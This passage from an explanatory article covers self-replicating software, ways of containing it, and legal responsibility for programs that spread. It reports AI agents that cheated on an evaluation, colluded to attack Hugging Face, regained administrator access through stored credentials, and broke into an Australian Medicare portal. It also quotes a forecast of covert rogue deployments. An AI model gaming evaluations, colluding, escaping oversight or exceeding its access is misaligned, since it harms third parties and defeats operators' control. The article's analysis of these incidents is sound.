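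Asking permission answers the objection about consent. Spafford describes "liveware", proposed by the computer scientist Harold Thimbleby, which carries information or updates between computers but announces itself and asks before doing anything. Permission also limits growth, because R can't exceed the number of people who agree. But permission doesn't correct faults, such as the bad estimate in the Morris worm. If users agree to run a faulty program, its author still has to find every copy to correct it.

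Bontchev's argument that an ordinary program can do the same job is the hardest to answer. An ordinary compression program saves as much disk space as one that replicates, and its user can delete it. Replication offers an advantage when nobody is available to reinstall a failed program, which is why the Xerox worms replaced lost segments. Even there, a central program could restart the missing segments, but that program could also fail.

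Bontchev accepted that some replication could be useful. He listed conditions a beneficial virus would have to meet and proposed a model he thought realistic. The remaining dispute was mostly about whether the benefits justified the effort of meeting such conditions.

### Keeping network Tierra inside a virtual machine

Ray proposed a different way to control evolving programs, which would let them spread over the Internet but never run directly on anyone's computer. In Network Tierra, his plan for the digital nature reserve he had proposed at Banff, volunteers would run copies of Tierra's virtual computer on their machines, and the organisms could travel only between those copies.

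Cohen's analysis helps explain why this should work. He identified three conditions that together let a virus spread without limit: users share information, they can pass on what they receive, and computers can run that information as programs. Removing any of the three would contain a virus but would also make computers less useful. Without sharing, for instance, an infection can't leave the group where it began, but the group can't benefit from outsiders' work. Cohen concluded that isolation was the only policy anyone could prove safe at the time.

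He also considered a less drastic limit, based on how many times information has passed from one user to another. If a file that has passed through eight exchanges reaches a program with a count of two, the program's count rises to nine, and so does the count of anything it produces. If the system blocks the use of information above a certain count, a virus can spread only so many steps from its source. But the same limit applies to legitimate information, so useful programs eventually stop spreading too.

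Network Tierra restricted the third condition, because a volunteer's real computer would handle the organisms only as data. Cohen wrote that a fixed interpreter (a program that runs other programs without changing itself) can't be infected, although the programs it runs can infect one another. Tierra fits this description well, since its parasites can exploit their neighbours without affecting the volunteer's files. A volunteer can also end every organism on a machine by closing one program.

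This containment depends on the virtual computer having no serious flaw. Tierra's organisms couldn't look for a flaw deliberately, but one of billions of mutated programs might exploit one by accident. The chance seems small for a virtual computer as simple as Tierra's. It would be larger if the organisms had access to files or other Internet services, and larger still if they could read about known flaws and plan ways to use them.

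### The attack on Hugging Face

AI agents can do both. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of how OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face in July 2026. Two members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it with a researcher from Redwood Research.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents for a cybersecurity evaluation. Some of their tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents with those tasks tended to look for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers. METR concluded that the agents in the attack were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation scored them.

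The attack didn't need reproduction to reach this size. OpenAI had started the agents, and more joined the discussion after it launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. An operator can start thousands of agents even if they can't copy themselves, and this is much easier than hiring thousands of human employees.

Participation in the attack spread among existing agents. METR examined 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began. Over 90% of them joined once others reported progress, although some may have taken part only briefly. An agent could become an attacker by reading a message, so nobody had to create a new one. For the people trying to stop the attack, this looks rather like a worm spreading among machines, except that the number of agents is limited.

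Agents also passed their work on without reproducing. The agent that started the main message board gave its notes to an agent it hadn't created, which had the same task and more time to complete it. The second agent then organised hundreds of others.

The attack slowed sharply after a large fraction of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at once around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR thinks an external process probably killed them but doesn't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. A self-copying population could have regrown from the survivors, as in the example of 1,000 bots.

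OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack until 20 July. It had received an alert about agent activity on 27 June, but staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. It took a compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing two days later. Delays like these are dangerous with any software, but especially with replicators. If 700 agents had doubled daily from 11 July until 19 July, when an alert prompted OpenAI's investigation, there would have been about 179,000, though they would probably have run short of computing power first.

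That later alert came from other agents, which were based on a different internal model. On 19 July, they found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access to an OpenAI system. Ending the earlier instances hadn't removed this material. Defenders therefore have to look for stored notes, passwords and accounts as well as running copies, even if the agents can't reproduce.

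During the clean-up in the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six small software deployments that agents had set up. A program that an agent starts isn't necessarily a copy of the agent. An agent that installs a web server, for example, hasn't reproduced.

By 23 July, OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of research models involved. Six days later, it shut down another, little-used version it had since found. It also moved the models' weights to restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. An operator can take these measures only for copies it knows about, so they would be much less effective against an agent that had already installed its model elsewhere.

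Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, worries about that next step. Platformer quotes her as writing that another jump in agents' ambition, cooperation and deceptiveness could motivate them to maintain a "covert, persistent rogue deployment" inside an AI company. Her forecast is about future agents, while the July attack supports the more modest conclusion that agents can escape their operator's control even when reproduction plays no part.

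### Proposed limits on AI self-replication

Some AI scientists want to prohibit unauthorised self-copying by AI systems before it becomes a practical problem. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety and published a statement listing several "red lines". One is that no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". This covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

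The wording covers what a system can do, not just what it does. Taken literally, it would prohibit the agents in the Fudan experiment even if nobody had asked them to copy themselves, because they could do so without a person's help. It might not cover Claude Opus 4.6 when it started agents that ran on Qwen's model, because Qwen is not a copy of Opus and is presumably less capable.

A ban on the ability to reproduce would also be hard to check. Cohen's proof means that no test can be right about every program, and an agent's ability depends on its tools and permissions as well as its model. A rule about deployment is easier to enforce because an operator can, for example, block an agent's access to its own model's files without predicting everything the agent might do.

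The Global Call for AI Red Lines, presented during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments to agree on international limits on AI by the end of 2026. The call leaves the choice of limits to them, but its supporting material gives self-replication without human authorisation as one possible example.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter agree to assess several serious risks from their most advanced models, including loss of control, and the code lists self-replication among the capabilities they should consider. Developers must judge the risk and reduce it to a level they can justify as acceptable, but the code doesn't prohibit models that can copy themselves.

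Developers' safety frameworks have tended to move away from specific limits on replication. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a threshold for models that could obtain resources and use them to run more copies of themselves, but the February 2025 version dropped that threshold. Anthropic's October 2024 policy replaced a similar threshold with a check on how well a model could work autonomously in general. OpenAI's April 2025 framework put autonomous replication in a category for further research, separate from the risks that had firm thresholds.

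Testing for autonomy in general is reasonable, because copying is only one of several ways an agent can get beyond its operator's control, and a general test may give an earlier warning. But such a test can miss a risk specific to replication, which is that one failure to contain an agent can become thousands before anyone notices the first. A framework could test for both autonomy and replication.

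If OpenAI started all the agents in the July attack, none of these limits on copying would have applied. The Beijing statement's separate red line for autonomous cyberattacks covers only those that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the attack required an emergency response from Hugging Face's security team but did no major damage to its systems or customers.

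## Who is responsible for software that spreads

When a bot does harm, the obvious person to hold responsible is its operator. A self-replicating program may have no operator by the time it does harm, which suggests that nobody is responsible for it. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent acts for a principal, so people can trace what it does to someone.
2. A self-replicating program, once somebody has released it, acts for no one.
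3. Its descendants may differ from the program that its author released.
4. People are responsible only for what they direct or could have foreseen.
5. Responsibility for a self-replicating program therefore gets weaker as the program spreads and changes.

The fourth step often goes unstated, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

Most agents act for a principal, but finding the principal can take time, as it did after the attack on Hugging Face. Even then, it may not be clear who is liable, because an agent may have several principals who can each blame the others, such as the company that trained the model, the business that deployed the agent and the user who typed the request.

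A released replicator often acts for someone. A password-stealing worm, for example, serves its author. Even if a worm only spreads, its author chose to release it. People can also be liable for things that don't act for them, such as a fire that spreads to a neighbour's field.

An ordinary computer worm's descendants are identical to it, but in an evolving population differences build up quickly. If one copy in a hundred carries a new heritable change, then after 100 generations a copy has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of matching the original.

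The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that people are responsible only for what they direct or foresee. An American appeals court held a worm's author to a stricter standard.

### *United States v. Morris*

In November 1988, Robert Morris released a worm that copied itself far more often than he had planned. A jury convicted him of a federal crime, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

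Prosecutors had charged Morris under a provision of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The provision applied to anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby damaged information or prevented its authorised use, causing losses of at least $1,000 in a year. Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended the harm as well as the access. He had wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security and had tried to make the worm use little computing time. If the law had required intent to cause harm, his miscalculation would have been a good defence.

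The court decided that "intentionally" applied only to the access. It didn't think the comma settled the matter, so it compared the provision with the 1984 version. That version had "knowingly" before both the access and the damage, but when Congress rewrote the provision in 1986, it put "intentionally" only before the access. A Senate report also supported the court's reading, because it showed that Congress wanted to protect people who accessed somebody else's files by accident.

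Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authorised access, because he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, whose computers were on the network. The court replied that he had used flaws in an email program and a user directory to get into other computers, a use unrelated to the purpose of either program. The worm also guessed passwords, and Morris had designed it to spread to computers where he had no account.

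Robert Tappan Morris received three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050 for releasing the 1988 Internet worm. Dealing with the worm cost each affected site from $200 to more than $53,000.

Morris put the worm on a single computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and its copies broke into other computers. The court attributed those break-ins to him because he had designed the worm to carry them out. He could be responsible without choosing each computer or knowing how many there would be.

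Congress has since rewritten the provision again. Someone who intentionally breaks into a computer and causes damage and loss can still be guilty without intending the damage, but the penalties can be heavier if the damage was reckless or intentional. An author who didn't expect a program to spread might therefore get a lighter sentence today but still be convicted.

Morris intended the break-ins and was wrong only about their number, so the decision doesn't settle how to treat an author who intended none.

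### Harm that evolves after release

Suppose a student releases a self-replicating program that mutates and asks each computer's owner for permission before copying itself. After many generations, a mutation removes the request from one copy, and its descendants spread without permission. The student never intended any unauthorised access, so the reasoning in *Morris* probably wouldn't support a conviction.

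The victims could still sue for negligence, and the outcome would depend largely on what the student could have foreseen. Courts usually require the general type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the House of Lords held the workmen's employer liable.

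By that standard, the student is in a weak position. Nobody could predict which mutation would occur or when, but natural selection favours copies that spread more, so the loss of a limit on copying is one of the easiest outcomes to foresee. A mutation that made the program delete photographs would be harder to foresee, because deleting them wouldn't help it spread.

No court appears to have ruled on software that evolved a harmful trait after release. The nearest comparison may be the law on escaped animals. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of an animal from a dangerous species is liable for the damage it does, even if the keeper was careful. If the animal escapes, that person remains its keeper until somebody else takes it. American law traditionally imposes similar liability, with an exception for native animals that have returned to the wild.

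Someone whose animal escapes can lose ownership of it and still be liable for the harm it does. In *Mullett v. Bradley* (1898), a New York court held that the owner of an escaped sea lion had no right to reclaim it from the person who later acquired it. The English rule on dangerous animals was written so that a keeper can't avoid liability just by losing the animal.

Evolved programs are more like the escaped animal's offspring than the animal itself. Offspring born in the wild have never had a keeper, so the rule that the last keeper stays liable doesn't obviously cover them. Another English law, the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981, deals with part of this problem by making it an offence to release a non-native animal into the wild, or let it escape, without a licence. The release or escape is itself the offence, whatever the animal's descendants do later.

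A similar rule for software would avoid the question of who is responsible for a program's thousandth generation, but it would still have to define which programs are dangerous enough to need a licence. People know far more about how tigers behave than about how a new program will. A Tierra organism, which runs inside a virtual machine, also hardly needs the same rule as a computer worm.

### How statutes classify programs

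A California criminal law mentions self-replication. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) defines a "computer contaminant" as instructions "designed to modify, damage, destroy, record, or transmit information" without the owner's intent or permission. It gives viruses and worms as examples and describes them as self-replicating or self-propagating. The legal database Counsel Stack showed the same wording in August 2026. *Overview of Recent Changes in California Computer Crime Laws* (DeGroot, 1991) reviewed the offence when it was still new.

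This definition gives replication only as an example, so a program that deletes files without copying itself can also be a contaminant. Permission matters more than replication, so Cohen's compression virus, which infects nothing without the owner's permission, would probably fall outside the definition.

The word "designed" could be hard to apply to a program that evolves. The student designed the original program to ask permission, but nobody designed the descendant that stopped asking. A prosecutor might reply that the student designed the copying routine, which still transmits information. But the offence also requires someone to introduce the contaminant knowingly, and the student didn't know that this version would exist.

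California's 2018 bot disclosure law instead classifies programs by automation. It defines a bot as an online account whose actions or posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person". The law forbids people to use bots to mislead others about whether they are dealing with a human, if the purpose is to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. This applies regardless of how many bots a person runs or how the bots came to exist.

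The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system as one that operates with some degree of autonomy, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The word "may" means that a system doesn't have to adapt to count as an AI system. Most of the Act's duties fall on providers, who develop systems or have them developed, and on deployers, who use them.

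The table applies the three definitions to five programs. The classifications follow from the wording and not from court decisions.

| Program | Contaminant in California | Bot in California | AI system in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Yes | No. It isn't an online account | No. It follows fixed rules |
| Automated account that posts weather reports | No | Yes | Only if it infers its outputs, for example with an AI model |
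| Coding agent doing what its user asked | No | Not unless it runs an online account | Yes |
| Worm built around a language model | Yes, if it enters computers without permission | Not unless it runs an online account | Yes |
| Tierra organism on a volunteer's computer | No. The volunteer has agreed | No | Probably not |

A worm built around a language model falls under two of these laws. It is a contaminant under one because of what it does to other people's computers, and an AI system under the other because of how it chooses its actions.

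### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the argument about foresight more generally in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that people are morally responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. Machines that learn in use change their behaviour in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict, so he concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

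Matthias included programs produced by genetic methods. He wrote that their programmers become creators of "software organisms" whose code they don't know and can't check for errors. That fairly describes Ray's position once parasites appeared in Tierra, even though he kept them inside a virtual machine.

Deborah Johnson disagreed in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015). She argued that complicated technology doesn't inevitably create a responsibility gap, because people decide how to design and use machines and what responsibilities go with them. A company that can't predict a machine's behaviour knows this, so it can answer for choosing to use the machine anyway.

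This seems the better view of most releases. Matthias's argument is more convincing for a particular action that nobody expected than for the decision to put an unpredictable program where it could do damage. The student couldn't control the mutation that removed the permission request but could have kept the program on an isolated computer.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the responsibility gap is four problems. Nobody may deserve blame, nobody may be able to explain what happened, the public may have no way to make officials or companies account for it, and the people involved may not see it as their job to prevent harm. Solving one problem can leave the others in place. For example, an insurance fund could compensate a worm's victims without anyone explaining why the worm spread.

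### Agency law and AI agents

American agency law doesn't normally treat an AI agent as its user's agent. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the law, a computer program can't be an agent because it isn't a person. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, and if it malfunctions unexpectedly, the legal consequences are the same as for any other tool.

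Treating an AI agent as a tool keeps responsibility with people, but the comparison fits poorly when the agent plans its own steps. If a hammer's head flies off, we can ask whether the hammer had a defect, but it is harder to say whether an agent has malfunctioned when it gets the right answer by unauthorised means.

Noam Kolt considered how far agency law could help in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Agency law deals with human agents who know things their principals don't, exceed their authority, or pass work on to other agents. AI agents raise all of these problems, but Kolt argued that the usual remedies may not work well on them. A fine or dismissal doesn't deter software as it might an employee, and a person can't easily monitor decisions that a model makes quickly and in ways that are hard to interpret. He proposed new technical and legal arrangements to make agents' activities visible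 and assign liability for them.

Passing work to other agents matters most for software that spreads. If an agent starts a copy to finish its user's task, the user is clearly connected to the copy. The connection is weaker if the copy starts more copies for purposes the user never mentioned.

Many laws depend on what a person intended, but Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argued in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs have no intentions in the legal sense. They recommended judging AI agents by objective standards, such as how a reasonable person would have behaved, and holding the people and companies that design and use the agents responsible. Otherwise, a company could avoid liability by giving a task to software instead of an employee.

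Their approach resembles vicarious liability, the rule that employers pay for wrongs their employees commit in the course of their work. It can apply even if the employer forbade the conduct. The rule would suit an agent that breaks into a database while researching its assigned topic. It would suit a worm less well, because a worm's author doesn't employ or supervise it. But the author is usually liable anyway for deciding to release it.

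Some recent laws and proposals deal with AI more directly:

- **California:** under AB 316, a law in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend themselves by arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether it caused the harm or whether the harm was foreseeable.
- **European Union:** the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When a court decides whether a product was defective, it must consider the product's ability to keep learning. Free and open-source software that people supply outside a commercial activity is exempt.
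- **Duties for AI agents:** in *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed giving AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons. Developers would build agents to refuse seriously illegal actions.

AB 316 rules out the simplest version of the argument that responsibility diminishes, but still allows the version based on foreseeability. The European exemption could matter for digital biota because hobbyists and researchers often give experimental software away. A duty to refuse illegal actions would help with a self-copying agent only if its copies kept the training that made them refuse.

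### The Medicare portal

A test of these ideas came in June 2026, when an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents that a minister released to parliament.

OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. It found a way to run commands on the server through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read some of the portal's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had read patient records or set up continuing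 access.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but didn't notify the government until 10 September. It sent the notice to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later.

OpenAI publicly apologised for the incident in late September, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). In October, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in Sydney that the breach should not have happened and admitted that OpenAI's response had been inadequate, Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports.

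It is less clear whether anyone will be held responsible for it in court. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* describes a government task force that was to consider whether a crime had occurred. In November, Arab48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), citing the Associated Press, still described the legality of the access as unclear.

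Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a story from a news aggregator that uses AI in its editing, goes further and claims that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. But a crime may have occurred even if nobody reported it. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) notes that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese didn't answer directly when journalists asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law.

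Intent is a likely obstacle to prosecution. Australia's Criminal Code makes unauthorised access to restricted data an offence if a person intends to cause the access and knows that it is unauthorised. OpenAI says that its models "took actions we did not intend" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). Morris intended the access but not the damage, whereas OpenAI denies intending the access, so the court's reasoning in *Morris* would not be enough to convict the company.

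The Code allows prosecutors to prove a company's intent through a corporate culture that encouraged or tolerated the offence. Such a culture would be hard to show from a single incident, but probably easier if the company kept running similar tests after learning what its agents did.

Self-replication didn't cause this difficulty, since the published accounts don't describe the agent copying itself. People who wrote worms have also escaped punishment because of gaps in the law. In 2000, prosecutors in the Philippines dropped charges against Onel de Guzman, who was suspected of writing the ILOVEYOU worm, because the country had no suitable law against releasing malware.

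Australia plans to change its law. In November 2026, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if an AI model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to stop it. Information Age quotes the cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, as saying that nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Arab48 points out that accepting the recommendations doesn't itself create any new offence.

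Under such an offence, a company's liability would depend more on its precautions than on its intentions. Australia already has a comparable offence for companies whose associates bribe foreign officials, with a defence for companies that had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Reasonable precautions are harder to define for a model whose weights anyone can download. If a criminal builds a worm around such a model, the developer can't recall the copies, so it would have to take precautions before publishing the weights.

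Companies would also have to report incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says companies now decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, and that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a legal requirement. OpenAI reported the Medicare incident 29 days after recording it, a delay that would have mattered much more if the agent had been copying itself.

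### Code that nobody controls

In the Medicare case, OpenAI was running the agent and could have stopped it. A dispute over Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from, concerned code that nobody could stop.

Users of Tornado Cash deposit coins into a shared pool and later withdraw the same amount to a different address. The service runs on smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain. In 2020, its developers permanently gave up the power to change or remove some of these contracts. The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, alleging that North Korean hackers had used it to launder money, and six users sued the Treasury.

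The Treasury relied on a law that lets it block property in which foreigners have an interest. A district court accepted the Treasury's broad definition of property. The court reasoned that the organisation behind Tornado Cash had an interest in the contracts because they earned it revenue, according to BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash*.

The Fifth Circuit reversed that ruling in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024, also cited as *Van Loon v. TREA*). It held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property under the sanctions law because nobody could own them or, as Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024) explains, stop others from using them. Even their creators couldn't, according to 600 Camp's *What is "property"?* (2024).

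These contracts don't copy themselves or evolve. Many computers hold copies of them, but only because the blockchain's operators store everything on it that way. Their legal status depended on no one controlling them.

The ruling would apply more naturally to a blockchain program that nobody could alter, whether or not it reproduced, than to an ordinary worm or Spore.fun's agents. The owner of an infected computer can delete the copy of a worm on it, even though nobody can delete every copy at once, and Spore.fun's developers kept a kill switch for their agents.

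The ruling also didn't give Tornado Cash's developers immunity. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, although it couldn't agree on charges of money laundering and violating sanctions. A Dutch court had convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in 2024.

### Reproduction, evolution and control

Whether anyone controls a piece of software matters more legally than whether it reproduces or evolves. The Treasury had no power to sanction Tornado Cash's contracts because no one controlled them. The lack of a controller also limits what a court can achieve. A court can order OpenAI to stop an agent running on the company's own computers, and OpenAI can comply. Ordering Morris to stop his worm the day after he released it would have been useless, because he had no way to do so.

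An author who gives up control of a program is still responsible for having released it. Morris controlled his worm until he put it on the network. An author who chose not to include a stop signal arguably deserves more blame for what follows, since the harm will be harder to end.

A program's ability to reproduce mainly affects how much harm it does and how easily its author could have foreseen that harm. Someone who writes a worm expects it to enter computers they did not choose. In *Morris*, the worm's ability to spread strengthened the case against its author because it showed that he meant to reach computers where he had no account.

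Evolution is a better reason to hold makers less responsible, because a descendant may do something that nobody intended or could reasonably have expected. But other software can raise the same problem. The student's mutated program and the Medicare agent both gained access that, according to their makers, nobody had intended. A law against careless release or failure to prevent harm could cover both programs without a court having to decide whether either was a digital biote.
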